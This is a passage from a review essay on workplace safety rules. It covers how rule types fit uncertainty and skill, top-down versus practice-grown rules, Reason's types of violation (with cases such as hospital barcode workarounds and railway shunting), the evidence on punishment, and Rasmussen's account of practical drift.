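| Several actions could be right, and the operator must choose using information that emerges at the time | Process rule | After an unexplained shutdown, read the alarm log and agree on a likely cause with the engineer before restarting. |
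| Much uncertainty, which the operator has no means of reducing beforehand | Goal rule | Keep the pressure below its limit, and put people's safety before production. |

Goal rules suit only tasks whose uncertainty cannot be reduced beforehand. If the operator can test the unit with water before letting chemicals into it, a process rule requiring the test is probably better than a goal. When no such test is possible, a goal rule is still worth having because it settles in advance what matters most, but it gives the least help to the people who know least about what to do.

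### Uncertain for whom?

Grote distinguishes the uncertainty in a person's surroundings from the uncertainty the person perceives, which also depends on ability, attitudes and motives. The same task can therefore call for different rules depending on who does it.

*What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* describes two nurses who made errors in what appears to be one task, giving patients their medicine. One, who had more than five years' experience, was busy and gave a patient co-codamol because he had taken it until a recent change to codeine. The other was newly qualified and did not know how to space out "when required" doses over 24 hours. A written dosing rule would have helped the new nurse. The experienced nurse needed something to interrupt her habit, such as a second look at the prescription.

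This supports giving novices more detailed rules than experts. *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* summarises the argument that people who lack their own action rules, and cannot yet derive them from process rules, need experts to impose some, at least for a time. But one rulebook usually has to serve everybody, and experts may find the novice's version tedious. An organisation could vary the rules with a worker's certified training, though experienced workers are also novices on a new machine.

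People also misjudge which mode they are in. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* recounts Reason's view that people naturally look for ready-made answers, so someone facing a new problem may well mistake it for a familiar one, perceive little uncertainty and see no reason to ask for help. Detailed rules can make this worse. In *Coordination in high-risk organizations*, Grote, Weichbrodt and colleagues (2008) warn that teams who share standard procedures may assume they also share an understanding of the situation, and so fail to notice when they need to talk. They suggest process rules that help a team switch from routine to open discussion, but acknowledge that writing good ones requires a better understanding of how teams coordinate.

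Explaining the reason for a rule may also help, because someone who knows why it exists has some chance of noticing when it no longer applies. Grote and colleagues cite a study of one airline pilot's handwritten notes in his emergency handbook. Almost 40% of the notes explained why a procedure was the way it was. One pilot is slim evidence, but his notes suggest that he wanted explanations the handbook left out.

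It is not always easy to tell afterwards which mode an error came from, and an organisation that classifies its errors wrongly will choose the wrong remedy. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, which covers accidents in South Korea from 2010 to 2017, attributes more of them to slips and lapses than to mistakes, and only two to violations. That would favour better checks over more procedures. But the lapses include cases where workers started dangerous jobs without a risk assessment or a work permit. Some of these workers may have forgotten, but others may have skipped the paperwork on purpose. The accident reports also did not record how skilled the workers were.

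### Freedom without the training to use it

Grote and colleagues tested how well one railway's rules matched the people who had to follow them. They classified 221 rules by Hale and Swuste's types, interviewed staff and watched them work. Shunters, who couple wagons and make up trains, had relatively little training and were reluctant to take responsibility, yet 20 of their 28 rules left them some room to decide. Signallers and train drivers were well qualified, but only 61 of the 155 rules on moving trains left such room. Of those 155 rules, 135 were action rules and only one was a goal rule.

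The rule-makers argued that shunting happens in so many kinds of place, from small stations to automated yards, that its rules cannot be very specific. Varied conditions call for flexible rules, but workers with limited training need strict ones, which is a problem for any scheme that matches rules to uncertainty. The railway was trying to improve the shunters' training. Grote and colleagues also suggest that rule-makers may pay less attention to shunting because it mostly endangers the shunters and not the passengers.

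A rule's type is also an imperfect guide to how much discretion it allows. Of the 28 shunting rules, 22 were action rules, so many of the rules that left room to decide must have been action rules. An organisation that counts its action rules could easily misjudge how tightly it controls people.

The same mismatch occurs between companies. According to Hale and colleagues, turning a goal into safe behaviour takes time, motivation, competence and authority. Large firms with complex technology usually have these and prefer flexible rules. Small firms find process rules hard to understand and often ignore them or apply only the parts that seem like common sense. They tend to ask for clear instructions, but also complain about the number of regulations these require.

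### Studies of performance

Grote and colleagues' railway study examined whether rules suit the people who use them, but it did not measure whether better-matched rules lead to fewer accidents. Direct comparisons are scarce, but Hale and colleagues cite one by Majumdar and Marcus (2001), which found that flexible environmental regulations based on outcomes raised productivity in electric utilities, while inflexible ones based on actions lowered it. This finding is useful evidence about cost but provides little evidence about safety. The flexible regulations were also better formulated, which may explain part of the difference.

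A study of technical service teams found that teams with more standardised work processes had more satisfied customers, and teams with more support for creativity had better technical performance. The best type of rule may therefore depend on which result an organisation measures, though neither of these results is an accident rate.

The closest evidence from dangerous work is an earlier study by Grote's group, which compared airline cockpit crews with anaesthesia teams. The cockpit crews had more rules, and a larger share of them were action rules. This fits the scheme, since a patient's body is less predictable than an aircraft. The researchers had expected teams with fewer rules to coordinate more by talking, but the anaesthesia teams talked less, perhaps because they relied on informal rules and on seeing one another's work. Cockpit crews that coordinated more explicitly performed better,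 so even people with a detailed procedure for nearly everything seem to gain from saying aloud what they are doing.

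## Rules imposed from above and rules grown from practice

Anaesthesia teams seem to rely on informal rules that do not come from any manager. Some safety researchers see such rules as a gap in the official system, and others see them as the part that fits the work best. In the first of two papers from 2013, Hale and Borys reviewed research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and described two models behind this disagreement. In the top-down model, experts design the rules and managers impose them, while in the bottom-up model, skilled workers develop the rules on the job. Other writers often call these Model 1 and Model 2, after a similar distinction of Dekker's.

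### Rules as limits that experts set

People who hold the top-down model assume that there is one best way to do a job and that experts can work it out in advance. Rules are then fixed limits on workers' freedom, and a good rulebook is a complete set of them. A worker who breaks a rule replaces the experts' knowledge with his own guess, so managers should suppress violations. The idea goes back at least to Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who timed factory workers in the late nineteenth century and wanted managers to prescribe their movements. More recent support comes partly from psychologists, and the research that Hale and Borys cover includes applied behaviour analysis, which uses feedback and rewards to change what workers do.

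Railway companies long worked this way. According to Heimplaetzer (2007), they treated the railway as "clockwork" that stayed safe as long as everyone followed strict rules that left hardly any room for interpretation. This makes sense for trains, because a driver approaching a bend cannot see beyond it and relies on a signaller he may never have met.

According to *The fog of work*, by Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, the top-down model is good for novices and for "golden rules" that people must never break because the consequences would be extreme. It also makes checking easier, since an auditor can compare what workers do with what the rules require. But it copes badly with anomalies, can lead to a culture of blame and leaves workers with little power.

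Companies react similarly when a regulator imposes detailed rules on them. Hale and colleagues report in *Safety regulation* that companies tend to see such rules as "not invented here" and follow only the letter of them, with as little commitment as possible. Small companies often wait for an inspector to visit, ask what to do, and do that. They may end up complying, but nobody at the company has thought about its hazards.

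The Netherlands has tried to deal with this by letting employers' federations, trade unions and professional bodies write the working-conditions rules for their own sectors. The government promised to repeal most of its detailed regulations once the sectors' versions were in place. Hale and colleagues doubt that this will reduce the number of rules. It may not do much for workers' commitment to the rules either, since a roofer would still see a rule negotiated by a national federation and a national union as imposed from above.

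People sometimes follow rules they resent, as English intensive care staff did with handwashing. The stronger argument against the top-down model is that companies usually know more than regulators about their own technology, and workers often know more than managers about the job. Hale and colleagues point out that, in extreme cases, a rule may be impossible to apply or even create danger because its author knew too little about how the work is done.

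### Rules as products of skilled practice

In the bottom-up model, the workers are the experts. Their rules are local and change with the work, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to different circumstances. A violation is therefore not bad in itself, and may mean that the written rule does not fit the work. Dekker advised organisations to study the gap between procedures and practice and to teach people how to adapt, rather than press them harder to comply. Much of the supporting research comes from sociologists and ethnographers who have watched people work, as Iszatt White did with road gangs.

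Hartley and colleagues looked for both models in health care, construction and logistics. They held thirty interviews or group discussions in each industry, and an ethnographer spent 25 days in each organisation. They found both side by side everywhere. Organisations relied more on top-down rules where they controlled the environment, and gave expert workers more freedom to develop their own practices where conditions kept changing. Delivery drivers, for instance, combined formal training in lifting with experience and tips from colleagues to get bulky goods into customers' homes.

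Hartley and colleagues rightly conclude that adapting rules does not necessarily compromise safety, but one of their examples should worry anyone who relies on workers' judgement. Workers asked for help with a heavy object if a colleague was nearby, but not if the colleague was busy or some distance away, even though the object weighed the same. Their informal rule depends on how convenient help is, and the injury it risks may take years to appear.

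Groups can agree on unsafe habits, and a habit is especially hard to correct when its harm comes late, as with the noise and vibration that Iszatt White describes. Written rules are part of the remedy. Bieder and Bourrier, who edited a book on the growth of safety procedures, point out that such rules constrain workers but also protect them against arbitrary orders, deviant shop practices and poor rules of thumb. The junior doctor whose consultant made him insert central lines wearing only gloves needed this protection. His unit's local practice was unsafe, and he could at least tell this from the written precautions.

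This answer requires somebody outside the group to examine its habits, and the pure bottom-up model has no such person. Hartley and colleagues list related weaknesses: informal rules are hard for novices to learn and for outsiders to audit, and organisations that rely on them undervalue the work of managing rules.

### Managing rules as a cycle

In their second paper, Hale and Borys propose a framework that combines the two models. It centres on monitoring and adapting rules, and writing new ones is only one part of the job. This suits most organisations, because they already have a rulebook but don't know how well it works. The Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH), a British professional body, published guidance based on the same review. Personnel Today described the guidance as nine steps aimed at senior safety professionals.

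The cycle starts with monitoring how people use the rules. Workers and their immediate supervisors have to do this because only they see the job every day. Monitoring often fails because managers rely instead on records, such as the repair signatures that supervisors misread.

Workers then need to tell their supervisors which rules cause trouble, and Hale and Borys want a regular, explicit dialogue for this. Blame is the main obstacle. A fitter who says a procedure does not work is usually also admitting that he has not been following it, and he will keep quiet if the last person to admit this got a warning.

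The supervisor then takes the problem to technical, safety and legal experts, who evaluate whether the rule is bad, or whether it is good and people need a better reason to follow it. Organisations often skip this step until after an accident, when it is hardest to do well. By then, investigators have found a violation, managers want to know who was responsible, and "the rule was wrong" sounds like an excuse.

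If the rule is bad, the organisation should revise it or scrap it. Scrapping is harder because Hale and colleagues observe that regulators are more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too heavily. Safety managers have much the same incentive, since they don't want to have deleted a rule that might have prevented a later accident.

Experts and users should write the new version of a procedure together. The experts know about hazards the users have not met, and the users know about practical problems, such as a valve behind a pipe that nobody can reach with the specified wrench. Drafting tends to go wrong when they try to cover every exception. Each addition makes sense by itself, but together they make the procedure too long to use on the job.

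The technical, safety and legal specialists then check and approve the new rule. This partly answers the complaint that outsiders cannot audit rules that exist only in workers' heads. Once a crew's informal method is approved, an auditor can read it, ask who checked it and see what evidence they had. But approval can be slow, and crews will not stop work for months to wait for it. They will use the method that works, and the official rule will be out of date before anyone issues it.

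Finally, managers have to communicate the rule and train people to use it. Researchers have paid less attention to communication and training because most studies of rule-breaking concern deliberate violations. *Safety compliance in a highly regulated environment* (2013), based on interviews with 24 contract workers in the Norwegian petroleum industry, instead examines what affects workers' knowledge of the rules. Workers who don't know a rule can break it unintentionally, and stricter discipline or a better attitude won't prevent that. This is a particular risk for contractors, who may have to learn a different set of rules at every site.

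Hale and Borys offered their framework to be tested in the field. It is well reasoned and draws on a large literature, but this does not show that companies which adopt it have fewer accidents.

### Changing the procedure before departing from it

The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier studied how maintenance crews at nuclear power stations deal with faulty procedures during planned shutdowns, when they have many jobs to complete in a short time. Hale and Borys's review includes her article *Organizing maintenance work at two American nuclear power plants* (1996), and she also compared American plants with French ones. At the American plants, managers expected workers to follow procedures to the letter, and workers largely could because there was a quick official way to get a faulty procedure corrected. The French workers she studied had less access to such a route and more often adjusted procedures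 informally.

This comparison suggests that strict compliance and worker influence can go together. A crew has little reason to break a procedure it can get changed within hours, but if the change takes months, the crew must choose between stopping the job and breaking the rule. Breaking it can then look like indiscipline to people in an office.

This evidence is limited, because Bourrier studied only a few plants, and American and French plants also differ in their regulators and staffing. She compared how people treated procedures, not how often they had accidents. Quick revision is expensive, because someone qualified to approve a change has to be available whenever the crews are working. A nuclear plant can afford this more easily than a small building firm.

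### Four revisions on the Norwegian railway

*Management of Safety Rules* (Hale, Heijer and Koornneef, 2003) uses railways to set out good and bad practice in managing rules. For the same European project, Larsen and Hale, in *Safety rule management within railways*, drew up an "ideal" framework and used interviews to compare it with how the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Britain managed their rules for track maintenance. Such interviews can show where a railway's system lacks a step, but not whether its absence makes track workers less safe.

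The most informative case is the revision of Norway's railway safety rules. Blakstad (2006) studied four of these revision projects, using project documents and interviews with the people involved. According to *Safety rule modifications in the Norwegian railway system*, a later paper on the same cases, the rules covered traffic operation and infrastructure maintenance. The existing rules were mostly prescriptive and came from long experience. The new plan was to derive goal rules from risk analyses, and then detailed rules from the goals. Senior levels of the organisation would set the general rules and lower levels the specific ones.

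All four projects abandoned the plan. The people doing the work thought it took too little account of what railway staff already knew about running trains safely. They started from the existing detailed rules instead and worked backwards to the goals, using the risk analyses as a supplement. Blakstad calls this "reverse invention".

The Norwegian case shows that detailed rules don't always come from above. The prescriptive rules there contained generations of practical experience, and managers tried to impose the flexible, goal-based approach. A company that replaces its action rules with goals out of respect for its workers' expertise could lose some of that expertise.

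But reverse invention has a serious weakness, because the projects judged the new rules by whether they agreed with existing railway knowledge. That check works well for catching a planner's mistake but poorly for catching one that everyone on the railway shares. Blakstad found that the process revived old knowledge, but she could not tell whether it produced any new knowledge.

Experience is a poor guide to disasters so rare that practitioners never get to learn from them. A signaller may break a rule a thousand times without a collision and reasonably conclude that the rule is unnecessary, even if breaking it once more would kill a hundred people. The Chernobyl operators may have thought their departures from procedure were just as reasonable, since all of them served the test they were preparing, as Reason notes in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*.

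The case for the top-down model is stronger for rare disasters, because analysts can combine records from many sites or calculate what would happen in an accident that has never occurred. It makes sense for analysts to set the limits and for practitioners to work out how to do the job within them. The Norwegian projects came fairly close to this when they used risk analyses to question railway knowledge. But analysts can be wrong too, especially about a technology with little history.

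Blakstad also found that the revisions turned railway staff's practical knowledge into more theoretical statements and left out much of the context. A future reader may know what a rule requires without knowing when it matters or why an older colleague would have hesitated. Writing down informal rules can therefore make them easier to audit but lose part of what made them work. It would help to record the reasons and awkward cases alongside each rule, and to retain some of the people who remember them.

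Calero Gonzalez (2024), in *Integrating Stability and Flexibility in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, examined how the British railway industry develops its standards and found that collaborative rule-making helped connect central control with local conditions. The greatest barriers to more flexibility were social, including poor understanding between professions. She also found good reasons for keeping some central control, since a local change that suits one control room can cause trouble for others that the people making it may not be able to see.

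### Whether taking part makes people comply

There is surprisingly little direct evidence that people will follow rules they helped to write. Nolan-McSweeney (2022), in *A study of the GB rail socio-technical system*, followed two national programmes that changed how Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, managed its rules and planned its engineering work. Her survey of frontline staff received 1,355 responses, a large number for this field, and she called for more input from the people who use the system. But the survey measured how staff perceived the changes, so it cannot show that more input would have led to fewer accidents.

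*Beyond human error*, a Texas A&M University study by Hendricks and Peres, tested how well factors from each model predict what workers do with procedures. Mitchell, writing for the university in *Worker safety goes beyond human error*, reports that workers who thought their procedures were good used them more, departed from them less, and had fewer incidents and near misses. Workers who found procedures useful also had fewer incidents. More experienced workers departed from procedures more often, which could mean that they knew when it was safe or that they had grown careless.

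These results support the bottom-up model's claim that the quality of a rule matters as well as the attitude of the person following it. They support worker participation only indirectly, on the assumption that workers write better procedures. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because someone who has had a near miss while following a procedure will probably rate it lower afterwards. Peres wants companies to combine the models, and the researchers say the findings need testing through experiments and studies that follow workers over time.

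A useful experiment on participation would have to separate two possible benefits: workers may write a better procedure, or they may be more willing to follow one they helped write. Researchers could have some crews revise a procedure, then give the revised version to other crews who had no part in it, while a third group kept the original. If both groups with the new version complied equally well, and better than the third, the improvement would come from the text, and one good crew could write procedures for a whole company. If only the crews that made the revisions complied better, every crew would have to do some of the rewriting itself, and the company would have to repeat the exercise as people left.

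## Why people break safety rules

Crews can break a procedure when they are busy, even if they helped write it and think it is a good one. HSE's guide for managers, *Reducing error and influencing behaviour*, attributes most violations to a desire to get the job done despite obstacles, and very few to sabotage. The obstacles differ, so managers need to know why people are breaking a rule before they can do much about it.

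James Reason became interested in violations after Chernobyl, where the operators made mistakes but also broke rules on purpose. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes four types. In a routine violation, a shortcut has become the normal way of working. In a situational violation, people cannot do the job within the rule at that place and time. An optimising violation serves a personal goal unrelated to the task, such as excitement or relief from boredom. In an exceptional violation, an abnormal event seems to require breaking the rule.

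HSE recognises only three types of violation and leaves out optimising violations. Reason himself doubts that they are a separate type, and uses the label mainly to acknowledge that people at work have more than one goal. But a manager with only HSE's list may look for a faulty rule or a missing tool when the real problem is boredom.

Other lists are longer or include different types. *Managing human reliability*, from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, lists "reckless" violations instead of optimising ones. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, lists six types, including violations that people commit for their employer's benefit. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 1998) adds unintentional violations, which people commit because they don't know or understand the rule. Hudson and colleagues admit that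 these are strictly errors, and HSE warns that people often mistake such errors for deliberate violations.

### Routine violations

Reason compares routine violations to the muddy tracks that people wear across the grass of a city park. People leave the paths because the track is shorter and nobody stops them from using it. At work, too, a shortcut saves a little time or effort every day, while the accident it might cause is unlikely and far off. Someone who takes off his ear defenders in a noisy workshop is more comfortable at once but may lose his hearing years later. Iszatt White found that road workers underestimated risks of delayed harm like this.

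After a while, people stop thinking of a shortcut as a violation. The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham rail crash, which killed 35 people, found that maintenance staff routinely ignored the prescribed method for certain tasks, and that poor supervision, training and testing had let this continue. New workers may learn the shortcut as the correct method and never find out that they are breaking a rule.

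The early signs are usually easy to see. People take the shortcut openly, experienced workers teach it to newcomers, and crews keep their own notes on how to do the job. At the petrochemical plant whose workers Reason describes, 56% of operators and 51% of managers used these unofficial "black books". Asking people what they think the rules are for also helps. In a study of Dutch railways that HSE cites, 95% of the workforce thought they could not finish the work on time if they followed every rule, and 80% thought the rules were mainly meant to assign blame.

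Reason recommends making compliance more rewarding, by writing procedures that describe the quickest workable way of doing the job, rather than deterring violations. In the park, this would mean paving the track. HSE advises managers to drop unnecessary rules, explain the rest, involve workers in drafting them and improve the equipment that makes people want to cut corners. But it also advises routine monitoring to make detection more likely. Monitoring seems right for routine violations, because workers could comply and fail to partly because nobody objects. Even comfortable ear defenders are less comfortable than none, so some good rules will always be a nuisance to follow.

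If managers increase inspections without fixing a bad procedure, people will probably follow it when an inspector is there and take shortcuts otherwise. The managers will then know less about the work than before.

### Situational violations

Reason explains how an organisation can cause situational violations by learning from its accidents. After each accident, it amends the procedure to forbid an action that contributed, so the range of permitted actions shrinks over the years. The range of actions the work requires may not shrink with it, and eventually some jobs can't be done without breaking a rule.

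His example is railway shunting. British Rail's rulebook forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. They had to wait until the wagons stopped, then climb down and couple them. But on some wagons the shackle was too short to reach when the buffers were fully extended. The only immediate way to connect these wagons was to stand between them as they met and couple them in the moment the buffers were compressed. In British Rail's last years, shunters died every year when the buffers trapped them. British Rail sponsored a study of the problem, *The Role of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents* (Free, 1994), and Lawton published a further study of shunters in 1998.

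HSE describes a steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death. His employer had provided harnesses but nothing to fix them to. If a supervisor had disciplined him earlier for not clipping on, the site would still have had no anchor points. He could have refused to work or avoided the supervisor, but neither would have made the steelwork safer to climb.

The remedy is to change the situation, for example by providing the right equipment, enough staff or a realistic schedule. The signs of a problem are often physical, and HSE suggests looking for makeshift changes to machines, such as lengthened levers, extra labels and blocks of wood. It also lists frequent false alarms, slow controls and awkward protective equipment among the things that encourage violations. Hudson and colleagues suggest asking workers what they expect to have to do rather than what they intend to do, because nearly everyone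 intends to follow the rules. If workers say they will probably have to break one, the manager should ask why, and why nobody has fixed the problem.

### Bar codes in five American hospitals

The most detailed study of situational violations comes from nursing. To prevent medication errors, many hospitals put a bar code on each dose and on each patient's wristband. The nurse scans both, and a computer compares them with the prescription. If the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong, an alert appears, and the nurse can either correct the error or override the alert and give a reason.

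Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008) studied how nurses at five hospitals used barcode systems to give medication between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29 and sat in on staff meetings. They also analysed a month of computer records from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

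They identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes on doorjambs, carts or supply cupboards, or wore them on their belts, and scanned the copies instead of the wristbands. Some prepared several patients' medicines at once, which made it easier to give a patient someone else's medicine. Others muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients. At some bedsides the computer cart was too big for the room or had to stay plugged in, so the nurse left it in the corridor and took only the scanner to the patient. She then could not see the on-screen warning if she scanned the wrong person.

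Koppel and colleagues found 31 probable causes, most of them outside the nurse's control. Patients chewed, soaked or lost their wristbands. Bar codes on medicines were smudged, torn or covered by another label, in some cases a label reminding staff to scan the bar code. The pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only one 40-milligram tablet. Batteries failed, so staff charged them continually, which made them fail sooner. One hospital group eventually replaced the batteries in all its machines, the kind of remedy that suits a situational violation.

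The nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the doses they recorded and 4.2% of the occasions when they gave a patient medicine. For more than three-quarters of the overridden doses, they reported only that the bar code would not scan. Faulty equipment probably explains many of these cases, but some nurses may have chosen that reason for convenience. The records also do not capture some of the most dangerous workarounds. A nurse who scans a copy of the patient's bar code on the doorjamb triggers no alert, so the computer records that she followed the procedure. A hospital that punished overrides would give her a reason to use the copy.

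Koppel and colleagues worked out which errors each workaround could cause, but did not count the errors or injuries that followed. They point out that their records of overrides show that a cause existed, but not how common it was.

Later research suggests the problem persisted. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017) reports that observers in Dutch hospitals saw nurses use workarounds in 66% of medication administrations. This is much higher than the American override rates, partly because observers can see workarounds that leave no record, though the hospitals and definitions also differed. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of interview and observation studies, still lists unusable bar codes, inflexible systems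 and distractions among the barriers.

### Aircraft on the line

Line mechanics, who service aircraft between flights, work in similar conditions. Drawing on studies by Van Avermaete and Hakkeling-Mesland (2001) and by McDonald and colleagues (2002), Dekker describes how a mechanic may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many faults for its next flight, perhaps far from the base where the airline keeps its tools and parts. Senior managers value mechanics who are good at improvising because they get aircraft away on time. The managers may not know how these mechanics do it, because they have no reason to ask when the aircraft land safely.

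Punishing mechanics is especially unhelpful. After an accident, they have reason to keep quiet about their informal methods, so investigators tend to see one person's violation instead of a system everyone relies on. The airline disciplines that mechanic and reminds the others to follow procedures, but it does not provide the missing tools, time or usable manuals, so the workarounds resume. McDonald and colleagues call this a "cycle of stability", in which the organisation reacts to each failure without learning from it.

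Dekker gives no sample sizes or violation rates for either study. The studies are good evidence of how informal methods arise and why managers don't notice them, but they don't show how often mechanics depart from procedure or how often doing so makes a flight more dangerous.

### Optimising violations

An officer on a long, uneventful voyage may steer closer to an approaching ship than the procedures allow, to relieve boredom and show off his ship-handling. He does this even though he has enough time, equipment and sea room to follow the procedures. James Reason says that such manoeuvres contributed to several collisions.

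According to Reason, the people most likely to break rules are young men with a high opinion of their own skill. They may be fairly experienced and no more prone to error than anyone else. His research on driving found that habitual violators overestimate their control over risky situations and think their skill will protect them.

Managers should look for optimising violations where work is monotonous, such as long spells of watching instruments, and where capable people see a rule as fussy or out of date. More varied work should help, as should letting people test their skills on a simulator. Colleagues' opinions also matter. Reason thinks people comply more as they get older partly because the people whose respect they want no longer admire risk-taking. A respected older officer who is visibly unimpressed by a close pass may therefore do more to discourage risk-taking than a memo from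 head office.

Some common remedies for rule-breaking can make it worse. Hudson and colleagues found that people who feel they can work safely without closely following procedures are more likely to violate them, and warn that extra training can strengthen this feeling. Training that shows people how they could misjudge a hazard is better than training that only makes them more skilful. Threats may also work poorly, because the typical violator Reason describes worries less than others about bad consequences.

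### Exceptional violations

The pipeline inspector who jumps into the pit to help his collapsed colleague commits an exceptional violation. Exceptional violations are rare and often hurried, so there may be no earlier pattern of behaviour. Managers therefore have to look for weaknesses in preparation, such as staff having read about an emergency but never practised for it. HSE recommends more training for abnormal situations, less time pressure on people facing a new problem, and risk assessments that cover how people might break the rules.

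HSE says that people who commit exceptional violations falsely believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. This is often true, but sometimes they are right. When gas exploded on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, the emergency procedure told staff to gather in the accommodation area. A fireball later engulfed the area, and most of those who had obeyed died. Some divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. An emergency plan that told people what to do if the gathering point became unsafe would have been a better remedy than discipline.

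Punishing people for exceptional violations is unlikely to deter someone who jumps into a pit on impulse. It may discourage people who have time to think from departing from a procedure even when they should. Dekker argues that people under pressure to comply want more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and that gathering it takes time they may not have.

### When one act fits two types

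The types overlap because "routine" and "exceptional" mostly describe how often people break a rule, while "situational" and "optimising" describe why. The shunter who stands between moving wagons because the shackle is too short commits a situational violation. Reason says that people who start this way often find the forbidden method easier and make it a habit. The shunter may then do the same with wagons whose shackles are long enough, which makes the violation routine as well.

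A manager should therefore check whether more than one label fits. Longer shackles would remove the shunter's original reason for breaking the rule, but he might carry on out of habit, so the railway would also need to check that he waits for the wagons to stop. Checks alone would still leave him unable to couple some wagons without breaking the rule.

Several causes can also combine in a single decision. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* describes observations and interviews with 23 consultant anaesthetists. Their violations depended on the rule, the situation, and the anaesthetist, both as an individual and as a member of a profession. The sample is too small to show how much each factor matters.

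### Does punishment work?

The main evidence against punishment is a survey of 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea oil and gas platforms, reported by Hudson and colleagues, who tested how well different factors predicted rule-breaking. Four factors predicted it well: expecting to have to bend the rules, feeling competent enough to work without them, seeing opportunities for shortcuts, and poor planning of the work. Together these accounted for 64% of the variance in how much people broke the rules. Supervision and punishment accounted for 20%, and adding them to the four factors raised the total only to 67%. Hudson and colleagues conclude that detection and supervision will bring only marginal improvements.

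This conclusion is too strong. Reason defines the first factor, expectation, as a person's estimate of how likely they are to break the rules. It is not surprising that people who expect to break rules report breaking them, and this may account for much of the 64%. Hudson and colleagues also report that the Shell companies in the survey had already largely solved their problems with supervision. If nearly everybody works under similar supervision, it can't explain much of why some break rules more than others. A company that has ignored violations for years might gain a lot from enforcing its rules.

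The survey does, however, give managers good reason to examine planning before blaming individuals. So does an earlier offshore study by Hudson and Verschuur, which asked people whether they had recently broken rules and whether they minded doing so. About 44% reported recent violations. Another 34% had not broken the rules but would not much mind doing so. Only 22.5% had not broken the rules and were uncomfortable with the idea. If managers fired everyone who had recently broken rules, most of the remaining workers would still be willing to break them.

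Hiring only obedient people is also dangerous. Hudson and colleagues report that most procedural problems in the American nuclear industry came from people following bad procedures rather than ignoring good ones. One instruction for testing a valve read "Open and close the valve". Its author wanted staff to check that the valve worked and leave it open, as they had found it, but people often left it closed. Someone inclined to question the instruction might have noticed the problem.

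### Do violations cause injuries?

Many studies have examined why people break rules, enough for Alper and Karsh to publish a systematic review of violations in industry in 2009. There is much less evidence on how often violations hurt anyone.

The usual explanation is that a violation removes a margin of safety, so a later error does more damage. A shunter who works between moving wagons may come to no harm until he trips. Hudson and colleagues add that violators tend to assume everyone else is following the rules. Someone who skips a check for flammable gas is relying on others not to make a spark. This explanation is plausible, and it shows why people can break a rule hundreds of times and reasonably feel safe. It also implies that most violations cause no injury, which makes the link between violations and injuries hard to measure.

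Some of the best figures come from a study of driving published in 1995, in which Parker, Reason and two colleagues surveyed 1,656 drivers. Drivers who reported more deliberate violations had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex and how much people drove, but those who reported more errors or lapses did not. The large sample makes this fairly good evidence that habitual violators are at greater risk, though a reckless temperament could cause both the violations and the crashes. Driving is also a poor model for work in which somebody else sets the schedule and supplies the tools.

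Self-reports can also miss violations. Workers may hide them, and Hudson and colleagues suggest that people who routinely break a rule may stop noticing and so can honestly deny it. Direct observation avoids this problem, but being watched can change how people behave. The observers in the Dutch bar-code research disguised what they were looking for, according to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a later paper on the same data.

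Evidence from accidents is easy to find but hard to interpret. James Reason's analysis of Chernobyl found that five of the seven human actions that led directly to the explosion were deliberate departures from written rules. But an investigator who knows how an event ended will judge the earlier decisions more harshly, and may call something a violation that the people involved considered normal work. Hudson and colleagues note that the same departure from a procedure is called "initiative" when it succeeds. Accident files leave out most of these successes.

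The Dutch researchers came closer to measuring harm, because they recorded both workarounds and medication errors as nurses gave out medicines, and found that the two were associated. The workarounds may have caused many of the errors, but workload could also contribute to the association, since a nurse with too many patients is more likely both to skip the scan and to pick up the wrong tablet. Medication errors are also an imperfect measure of harm, because many wrong doses do no lasting damage.

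## How practice drifts away from the written rule

Once a violation is routine, people compare the next shortcut with that habit instead of the written rule. Over several years, a crew can move far from its procedure without anyone deciding to, because no single step has to look reckless to the person taking it. Safety researchers call this drift, and it can happen to managers and regulators as well as workers.

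### Three boundaries

The best-known account of this drift is in Rasmussen's 1997 paper, which also explains why people almost never follow rules to the letter. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the company can afford. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, it demands more than people can or will bear. Beyond the boundary of acceptable performance, people lose control of the hazard and an accident can happen.

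People constantly vary how they work inside this space because conditions vary. Rasmussen compares these small changes to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Random changes alone would not move work in any consistent direction, but managers press for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push work away from the other two boundaries and towards the boundary of acceptable performance.

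Companies notice when they are losing money and workers notice when they are exhausted, but both get much less warning when they approach the safety boundary. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a web page on industrial safety, major accidents are so rare that people have little information about where the boundary lies, and new technology or a change in the organisation can move it. People therefore rely on their own sense of where it is, and they are safe only while that leaves some margin for error. Safety campaigns can help preserve the margin, but Rasmussen thinks they work only while managers keep them up, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops.

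Backup protections make the boundary even harder to see. A hazardous plant usually has several defences, so when a worker bypasses one, nothing happens. He doesn't learn that he has reduced the protection, and he may not know that someone in another department is bypassing a different defence. Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of the Herald of Free Enterprise, the ferry that sailed with its bow doors open. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had all made the ship less stable, and operations managers had put the crew under time pressure. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see how all the decisions combined.

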